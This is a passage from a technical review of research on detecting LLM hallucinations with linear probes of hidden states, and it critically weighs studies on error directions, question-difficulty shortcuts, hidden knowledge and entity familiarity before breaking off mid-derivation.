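Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is "overwhelmingly dominated" by the shift in means. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the result follows almost automatically from the method. Deleting the component along δ makes the two class means equal, and *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The same would happen with any property that a linear probe can detect.

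The four-point example shows this too. After the deletion, every answer is a multiple of (1, 2). The correct answers are 0.8 and 2.0 times that vector, and the wrong ones are 1.0 and 1.8 times it. Both classes average 1.4, and the AUROC is 0.5. A nonlinear rule could still separate them perfectly, since the wrong answers lie between the correct ones. In another comparison by Lee and colleagues, a small neural network given the full hidden states scored within 0.002 of penalised regression in all nine cases, which is better evidence that the real signal is linear.

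"Dominated" also overstates the role of δ, which wrongly scores the incorrect answer below the correct one in about one pair in six, compared with one in 21 for penalised regression. The other dimensions help even though their class means don't differ, because they are correlated with the noise along δ and the probe can use them to cancel some of it. LDA does this in the example when it turns (−2, 1) into (−10, 6). Shrinkage LDA closes about 73% of the gap between δ and penalised regression, which supports the view that most of the gap comes from covariance. It is less clear how much the penalty itself helps, because the paper gives 0.928 for unpenalised regression in one place and 0.950 in another.

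The supplied answers are better matched in length than those in Duan and colleagues' HaluEval experiment. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial. Length therefore cannot be the main explanation, but wording and style could still be, such as the denials common among TruthfulQA's true answers.

Lee and colleagues also ran a small causal test on Qwen2.5 7B. They shifted the model's hidden states along δ, and its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by 5.8 percentage points between the two ends of the range. Shifts along ten random directions produced no trend. They define δ as pointing towards hallucination, so adding it should lower accuracy, but accuracy rose. They also describe the positive shift as a move away from hallucination, so the sign must have flipped somewhere between the definition and the experiment.

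#### A different direction for each dataset

The directions from the three datasets have little in common, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.12. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.013, so the directions do overlap, but too little to be of much use on another dataset. Along its own δ, a dataset's class means lie about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.12 to that δ, assuming the same spread and bell-shaped classes, the gap shrinks to about 0.18 and the AUROC is about 0.55. Even after adapting to 500 labelled examples from a new dataset, probes on Mistral 7B averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

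Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination with its own direction. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine of 0.849 between the halves. But the halves also share a format, a set of authors and a habit of phrasing true answers as denials. The high cosine is what one would expect if δ reflected any of those, so the test can't separate the two explanations. (Whether a general direction exists alongside such task-specific ones is a question for the section on transfer between short-answer tasks.)

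### Answer-ness and correctness

The choice of which hidden states to subtract matters as much as the choice of estimator. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared two displacements on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, mostly with four options:

d_standard = h(Q, right answer) − h(Q, no answer)

d_contrastive = h(Q, right answer) − average of h(Q, wrong answer)

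They scaled every hidden state to length 1 and averaged each displacement over 50 questions. On test questions, they chose the option that lay furthest along the resulting direction. The contrastive direction is again the difference of means, with its sign reversed so that it points towards the right answer.

| Model | Output probability | Right minus no answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
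| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The standard displacement was far more consistent across questions than the contrastive one, but in two of the three models it did little better than guessing. Armstrong and colleagues say that it encodes "answer-ness", the change that any answer causes. In a simplified picture, every answer adds a vector a to the hidden state, a right answer also adds c, and a wrong one subtracts c. The standard displacement is then a + c, and the contrastive one is 2c. If a is much larger than c, the standard displacement mostly measures whether there is an answer at all, a weakness it shares with the transition directions of 2024. However, at layer 12 of the Llama model the two directions were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.99, and the standard one did slightly better (58.0%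 against 53.2%).

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. But their baseline was weak because it scored each option by the average log-probability of its wording, without showing the model the competing options side by side. A model may choose better when it can compare the options, so part of the gap between the hidden states and the output could come from this scoring method.

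The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where a direction computed from 50 of the dataset's own questions beat the output probabilities by 38 to 52 percentage points in all five models that Armstrong and colleagues tested (1 to 8 billion parameters). Some of that advantage may come from the wording of the answers, since the surface features that Namjoo and colleagues measured partly separate the dataset's true answers from its false ones.

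Hidden states can also improve a stronger baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to a detector that already used several kinds of output-side information raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the detector was already close to the maximum score without them, the gains were below 0.005.

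### Results on the model's own answers

A hallucination detector has to work on text that the model itself wrote. Lee and colleagues tested this in a pilot, which they report among their limitations. They used the δ computed from the dataset's paired answers to score 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated to TruthfulQA questions, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477. With this many answers the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. They also computed a new δ from the generated answers, and its cosine with the old one was −0.095.

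Lee and colleagues contrast the 0.477 with an AUROC of 0.943 on paired answers, but the 0.943 comes from a full regression probe and the 0.477 from δ alone. A fairer comparison is the 0.815 that δ alone reached on TruthfulQA's paired answers with the base version of the same model. By that comparison, δ still drops to about chance (0.5) on the generated answers. The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and it gives no score for a probe trained on the generated answers. It therefore shows that the paired-answer direction fails on this model's own text, but not whether another direction would work.

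Armstrong and colleagues found a similar failure. On TriviaQA, they had a model generate five answers to each question and used the contrastive direction from ARC-Challenge to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the greedy answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to format, since the generated answers were often long sentences and the ARC answers were short. But the questions also came from a different dataset, so format may not be the only cause.

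The oldest of these experiments had the best result. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next one by greedy decoding, and had three people check the 245 factual sentences it produced. Their classifier, trained only on supplied statements, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the layer, compared with 0.60 for the classifier based on BERT. Its accuracy was 56% to 64%, lower than on supplied statements, partly because it classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Using some of the generated sentences to choose a new threshold raised accuracy on the rest to as much as 71%. So a classifier trained on supplied text can still partly separate true from false in generated text. This may be because the true and false supplied statements mostly shared a template, which gave the classifier fewer differences in style to learn.

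### Reading an answer and writing one

A model computes the same hidden states at each token of an answer, apart from rounding, whether it writes the answer itself or receives it as input after the same question. Testing on the model's own answers differs from testing on supplied answers because the two sets contain different answers.

Supplied wrong answers often contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and δ can pick up that low probability, which is mostly absent from the model's own errors. The model's own answers also share one style whether they are right or wrong, while the right and wrong answers in a dataset may come from different writers or follow different instructions.

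The questions also enter δ differently. As a simplification, treat each hidden state as the sum of a question part q and an answer part a. With paired answers, each question appears in both classes, so q roughly cancels:

δ_paired ≈ average a (wrong) − average a (right)

A model that answers each question once gets some questions right and others wrong, so q no longer cancels:

δ_own ≈ [average q (questions it gets wrong) − average q (questions it gets right)] + [average a (wrong) − average a (right)]

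The first bracket reflects how hard the questions are. A probe trained on the model's own answers can do well by recognising hard questions, but δ_paired contains almost no information about difficulty. This could explain why the two directions in Lee and colleagues' pilot were almost at right angles, though they didn't test this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that question difficulty accounts for much of what such probes detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with predictors based only on features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 2.4 percentage points over the best of these predictors, a difference within the noise. The paper argues that a model has to represent a decision it makes, such as whether to refuse, but need not represent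 whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model.

A model's hidden states could reveal at least some of its own errors because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, the model commits to each token before it has worked out the rest of the sentence. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a natural choice, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences continue from there. GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. In cases like this, the model may well have the information needed to identify the completed sentence as false. But if it learned an error from its training text as fact, it may hold no information that contradicts the error. TruthfulQA's questions were written to invite such errors, so Lee and colleagues' pilot may have been an unusually hard test.

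## Where the signal sits in an answer and what it adds to output probabilities

Orgad and colleagues trained and tested their probes on answers the models had generated, which avoids the mismatch between supplied and generated text. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The models answered in free form with greedy decoding. The researchers dropped refusals and usually counted a reply as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position.

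In free-form replies, the choice of which token to probe matters a great deal. Earlier researchers often probed the last token, which in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" comes well after the exact answer, "Hartford".

### From the question to the exact answer

Orgad and colleagues found much the same pattern in nearly all models and datasets. The probe already works fairly well at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Its AUROC falls as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again towards the end of the reply without getting back to the peak. Middle and later layers usually work best. These are the figures for TriviaQA:

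| Detector | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B base | Llama 3 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Best output-probability baseline | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Under greedy decoding, the question determines the whole reply, so later tokens add no new information about whether the model will be right. The peak at "Hartford" probably occurs because a linear probe can read the existing information more easily there. The hidden state at "Hartford" combines the question with the answer, whereas the one at "The" mostly helps predict the next few words.

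Detectors based on output probabilities also improve when they use only the exact answer tokens. For Mistral 7B Instruct, a detector that uses the lowest token score in the whole reply has an AUROC of 0.63, which rises to 0.75 with this restriction. Elsewhere in the reply, a word like "iconic" may have a low probability without being wrong.

To save computation, Orgad and colleagues located these tokens in two ways. If a reply contained the reference answer, they searched for that string. Otherwise, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct to extract the answer. The boundaries of right answers therefore follow the dataset's wording, while those of wrong answers depend on a model's judgement, and a probe could pick up this difference. Extracting every answer with the same model would remove it.

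The last row of the table bears on the claim in the paper's title that models know more than they show. The probe scores between 0.82 and 0.85 in all four models. The best output-probability baseline matches it in the base models but falls behind in the instruction-tuned ones, by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. Instruction tuning may have made the output probabilities less informative while leaving the hidden states about as informative as before, but this is only a guess because the prompts also differed between base and tuned models. On two other factual datasets, the probe beat the baselines in the base models too, by 0.02 to 0.06.

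The gaps are larger outside factual recall. WinoBias asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either fit or contradict a gender stereotype. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe reached 0.92 on WinoBias, while the best output-based score reached 0.59. But the probe already reached 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model answered. Models often fail on sentences that contradict the stereotype, so a probe may do well by recognising those sentences.

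### Predicting errors from the question alone

The same concern applies to trivia. A probe at the end of the question might detect something about the model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact, or only that the question is of a kind models tend to get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) calls the first private information and the second public information, which any other model can also get by reading the question.

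In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction at the last token of TriviaQA questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted whether the coming answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, without using the answering model's hidden states. This baseline scored 0.76 to 0.85 and beat the direction for five of the six models. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, since logistic regression usually outperforms a plain difference of means.

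The order reversed on other factual questions. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked which country a city is in, the direction from TriviaQA scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the embedding baseline 0.66 to 0.71. So the hidden states seem to contain information about the model's own competence that carries over to new questions, and this information looks a lot like familiarity. On questions about birth years, the right answers with the highest scores from Mistral 7B concerned Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. A high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Replies of "I don't know", which the researchers counted as wrong, had the lowest scores, so part of the AUROC comes from predicting that the model will decline to answer.

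Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how well hallucination can be predicted from the question alone. They ran the questions through a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly. On five short-answer datasets, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83.

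The text encoder's AUROC of 0.83 came from ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions on which Llama's accuracy varies widely between subject areas. A probe, which is a small neural network trained on Llama's own hidden states, scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subject areas absent from training, the text encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. Most of the text encoder's original score therefore came from recognising the subject area, but the hidden states kept an advantage of 0.13 without that shortcut. Seo and colleagues treat such differences as a measure of the model's self-awareness, but the measure is rough at best because AUROC values don't add up like quantities of information.

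If a model works through a problem before answering, its state at the end of the question should reveal less about whether the answer will be correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), using mathematics problems and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the AUROC of a linear probe from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form a linear probe can't read. On competition problems, they could also predict how hard students had found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

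Wrong answers can also be predicted partway through the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 on logic questions, using the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. Only 45 of those 412 replies were wrong, so the figure is imprecise.

A probe that reads only the question can predict that an error is likely, and an application could use that prediction to look the fact up before the model answers. The probe can't detect a particular false answer, because it gives the same score to every answer the model might produce.

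### Thirty answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and these categories covered 96% of the errors made by Mistral 7B Instruct. They trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of the greedy answer alone.

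| Pattern in the 30 samples | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The model refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| It is right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer appear about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| It gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, Mistral 7B Instruct gave more than 20 different names, and only one of its answers was the correct one, Frederick Forsyth. Probes detect this kind of error well, but they do much worse when the model repeats the same wrong answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once.

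This is roughly what one would expect from a probe that measures uncertainty. Sampling can also show how much a model's answers vary, without access to its hidden states, and semantic entropy measures that variation. A confident error repeated 29 times shows little variation. However, the AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 doesn't directly show how well a probe separates consistent errors from right answers, because each probe had to distinguish one pattern from all the others, including other kinds of error. Consistent errors are also not always hard to recognise, as the corresponding figures on WinoBias were 0.79 to 0.90.

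Orgad and colleagues also used their error-detection probe to choose among the 30 answers. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the chosen answer was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 67% for the most frequent answer. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 73%, 69% and 71%. With the base models, the probe did no better than choosing the most frequent answer. It was right 62% of the time against 65% for Mistral, and both methods were right 68% of the time for Llama.

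Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the pattern of answers. On questions where Mistral 7B Instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, a random pick was right 15% of the time and the probe's pick 53%. In the World Heritage case, the probe chose Blaenavon. Choosing the most frequent answer fails on all these questions by definition. On questions that the model mostly got right, the probe's pick was right 89% of the time and the most frequent answer 99%.

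The 53% result is some of the better evidence that hidden states contain information about the truth of an answer and not just the difficulty of a question. But Orgad and colleagues didn't use output probabilities to choose among the same 30 answers, so the result doesn't show that this information is absent from the output.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that a scoring method puts in the right order. One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. With two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking by answer probability put three pairs in the right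 order, so K = 3/8. P(True) got five right. A linear probe on the hidden states got all eight. (The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would have rejected every answer, including the right ones. K depends only on the order.)

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers collected a greedy answer and 1,000 samples, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it could not simply have learned the facts.

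For every model and question type, the probe had a higher K than all three output-based scores: answer probability, length-adjusted answer probability and P(True). The average relative gap was 40%. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that the probe ordered 70% of pairs correctly when the best output-based score ordered 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller run with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

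These gaps depend on which scores are compared. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as a lead over every possible output-based score, but they tested only three. They trained the probe on labelled answers but did not train any of the output-based scores. A classifier trained on both answer probability and P(True) might have narrowed the gap. But they also tried only one kind of probe, and a better one might have widened it.

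#### Answers the model never gives

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates. Absence from 1,000 samples shows only that an answer is very rare, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing.

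The reference answer comes from a dataset and the others from the model, so the probe might be recognising it as foreign text, but the training data make this less likely. The correct training examples were the model's own greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature and so tend to be less probable. If the probe had learned to use low probability as a cue, it would have associated it with error and ranked an answer the model almost never gives near the bottom.

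Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation. The model produced no correct answer for 56% of the questions, and the 9% are about one in six of those. A random ranking would put the correct answer first equally often if each question had about five distinct wrong answers. A thousand samples will often contain many more than that, but the Volvo example lists only six different answers in all. The result would be more convincing if reported alongside the rate expected by chance for each question.

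Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to select one of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The selected answers were correct 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for the answer with the highest probability. The probe had a 40% advantage in ordering pairs, but its gain over output probability in selecting answers was 1.4 percentage points. Selecting a correct answer whenever the model had produced one would have given 44.3%, so the probe selected a wrong answer on nearly half of the questions where a correct one was available. The comparison omits P(True), the output-based score that ordered pairs best.

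### Controlling for output confidence

Even if a probe beats output probabilities, the two may largely measure the same thing. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, estimated the overlap with a partial correlation. The method takes a probe score x, an error measure y and a measure of low confidence z, and converts each to ranks. It predicts x from z with a linear regression and keeps the part that z fails to predict, then does the same for y. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two remainders. With a single control variable, it equals

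r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the probe correlates with errors at 0.5, and low confidence correlates at 0.6 with both the probe and errors. Controlling for confidence reduces the correlation between the probe and errors to (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, a drop of 56%.

Carmichael controlled for the probability of the most likely next token and for the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and to 0.140 when the controls included a small network trained to predict the errors from the last layer.

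The remaining signal varied widely between models. The partial correlation was 0.313 for Mistral 7B and 0.255 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, below Carmichael's detection floor of 0.15. Mistral and Llama have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size, so training must account for at least some of the difference. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the partial correlation fell from 0.297 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even though the model had become much better at predicting text.

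#### Why 60.3% doesn't apply to factual errors

Carmichael measures error as the loss on each token of ordinary Wikipedia text, not as factual correctness. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because this loss is computed from the output probabilities, a strong link with confidence is almost guaranteed. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so the link between truth and confidence can be much weaker. On false but fluent statements from TruthfulQA, Carmichael's probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57, which suggests that they detect something other than truth.

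The control also measures something narrower than whether a model knows something: how much a monitor gains by reading hidden states in addition to output probabilities. If a model represents an answer as doubtful and therefore gives it a low probability, the control removes the signal that the probe and the output share, even though that signal may reflect real knowledge.

By that standard, Carmichael's practical gains look small. On three question-answering datasets, flagging the 20% of items with the highest probe scores caught, in most cases, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors that a confidence-based detector had missed when flagging the same share of items. But any two detectors that disagree will catch some different errors. On GPT-2's ordinary text, the probe caught 14.9% in this way, while random flagging would have caught 13.0%. Carmichael did not calculate the rate for random flagging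 on the question-answering datasets.

The two sides partly agree, in that Mistral has a larger gap than Llama in all three studies. This holds for the difference between the probe and the output probabilities on TriviaQA after instruction tuning, for Gekhman and colleagues' measure of hidden knowledge, and for Carmichael's partial correlation. The exact model versions differ, and Gemma, which has the most hidden knowledge, does not stand out in Carmichael's results. Still, how much a probe adds to output probabilities seems to depend heavily on the model, so an average over 14 models is a poor guide to any one of them.

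#### Adding hidden states to a confidence score

The most direct test measures, against labels for factual correctness, how much a detector improves when it uses hidden states as well as output probabilities. Seo and colleagues ran such a test with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model to answer in one word, which concentrates its confidence in the first token, and used the highest probabilities for that token as a score. They then trained a second detector on both this score and the hidden states.

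| Test data | One-word confidence | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA, no either/or questions | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mintaka, new subject areas, no either/or questions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

On the original ParaRel, adding hidden states raises the AUROC by 0.20. But the small text encoder reached 0.83 on this dataset from the question alone, so much of the gain comes from information about the question. On the other three test sets, which remove some of these shortcuts, adding hidden states changes the AUROC by between −0.01 and 0.03. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* also found small gains on multiple-choice questions.

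A probe should also outperform predictions based on an answer's visible text. Villuri and colleagues report that when a model writes its own answers, ten simple features of the text match or beat hidden-state probes. They also built a task without such textual cues, in which the model judges a proposed final position for an ant moving around a grid. On short paths, which the model can partly follow, a probe had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.59 for the model's output scores. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The hidden states held extra information mainly when the model could do some of the computation.

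## Whether the signal tracks truth, recall or quirks of the test data

A high AUROC shows that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones, but not what it detects. It may detect truth, meaning that the hidden states represent whether the answer is correct. It may instead detect recall, meaning that they represent whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject, which usually goes with being right. The probe may also rely on a quirk of the test data, such as the extra length of HaluEval's wrong answers.

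On an ordinary test set, all three can produce the same AUROC. They make different predictions about less ordinary cases:

| Test case | Probe detects truth | Probe detects recall | Probe detects a quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that the model strongly associates with the subject | Flags it | Misses it | Depends on the wording |
| A lucky guess about an obscure subject | Accepts it | Flags it | Depends on the wording |
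| Right and wrong answers to the same question, in the same style | Separates them | Separates them only if recall differs | Fails |

A linear probe adds up thousands of numbers, so it may use information about truth, recall and quirks of the test data all at once. The practical issue is how much each contributes.

### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that recall contributes most. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model is using a real association. They call this an associated hallucination. If the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has stored nothing, the error is an unassociated hallucination. (These birthplaces only illustrate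 the idea. The dataset asks for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates.)

To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If P is the distribution before blocking and Q the one after, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P/M). It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. If blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1, with everything else counted as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.28. If it lowers "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is below 0.001. Wrong answers counted as associated if their divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

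Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral 7B had a similar split. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but these were more common for famous people. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest. Unassociated errors rose from 34% to 94% between the same two groups.

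Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
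| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states do. In these cases, a probe may largely be detecting that the subject is obscure. For associated errors, page views and output probability are no better than guessing, while the best probe reaches 0.69, so the hidden states contain some further information. That information could concern truth or the type of question, if the model gets birth dates right more often than mothers' names, for example.

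An overall AUROC can obscure this weakness. With errors in their natural proportions, a probe with the two figures in the first row would score 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. Associated errors also resemble the consistent errors that Orgad and colleagues' probes predicted least well.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it had got wrong while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had produced associated errors about as often (28%) as those it had answered correctly (29.5%). After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors. The training was a single pass through 2,000 examples, and longer training might have done better.

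#### Whether the argument is circular

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors into associated errors, where the answer depended more on the subject, and unassociated errors, where it depended less. They report that associated errors depend on the subject much as correct answers do. They acknowledge that the sorting guarantees part of this result, but point to two interventions they did not use for sorting. Corrupting either the hidden states at the subject's tokens or the hidden state at the last token strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

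These interventions are not fully independent, because they all disrupt the same route. Information about the subject starts at the subject's tokens and moves through attention to the last token. If blocking attention changes the answer, damaging the information at either end will probably change it too.

The page views are better evidence because they don't come from the model. They also help with another problem, which is that a name can shape a guess even when the model has no stored knowledge of the person. A Korean surname, for example, makes a Korean name for the father more likely. Such guesses should be at least as common for obscure people as for famous ones, but associated errors were rare among obscure people.

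Circularity is also less of a problem for the detection results. Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject doesn't prevent the hidden states from also representing truth, and the detectors trained on associated errors could have learned to use that information. But these detectors used hidden states from before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact answer tokens, so a probe there might exceed 0.69.

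Splitting the correct answers in the same way would be a useful test. Some of them presumably depend little on the subject and are lucky guesses. If probes detect recall, they should misclassify these as errors. Cheang and colleagues used the correct answers to set the threshold but did not split them.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, describe a mechanism that could produce a recall signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

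h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any given token, and each direction d, or feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities of each type. They then ranked the features by their smallest difference across the four types and picked the highest. One of these features is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

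These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Preventing the model from adding anything to its hidden states along that direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the features may matter less at their normal strength.

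Adding the unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the entity, the same route that Cheang and colleagues blocked. An unfamiliar name may therefore weaken recall and leave the model to guess, which would explain why unassociated errors are easy to recognise.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related circuit that may explain some of its errors. Features that promote a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. The familiar-entity features were active, and strongly inhibiting them produced a refusal. The name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact, so a signal based on familiarity wrongly suppressed the refusal.

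Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors when the model does answer. The best one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 before the answer began. The same feature also activates on ordinary text about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" and a game whose platforms are "TBA". It seems to represent missing information rather than falsehood.

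### Statements about things that don't exist

If hidden states represent familiarity as well as truth, a probe that can only choose between "true" and "false" will have trouble with unfamiliar statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned are true or false.

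They trained several two-way probes, including a difference of means, on the true and false statements. They also let the probes abstain using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

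A simplified model shows how this can happen. Write a hidden state as

h = m + t u + k v

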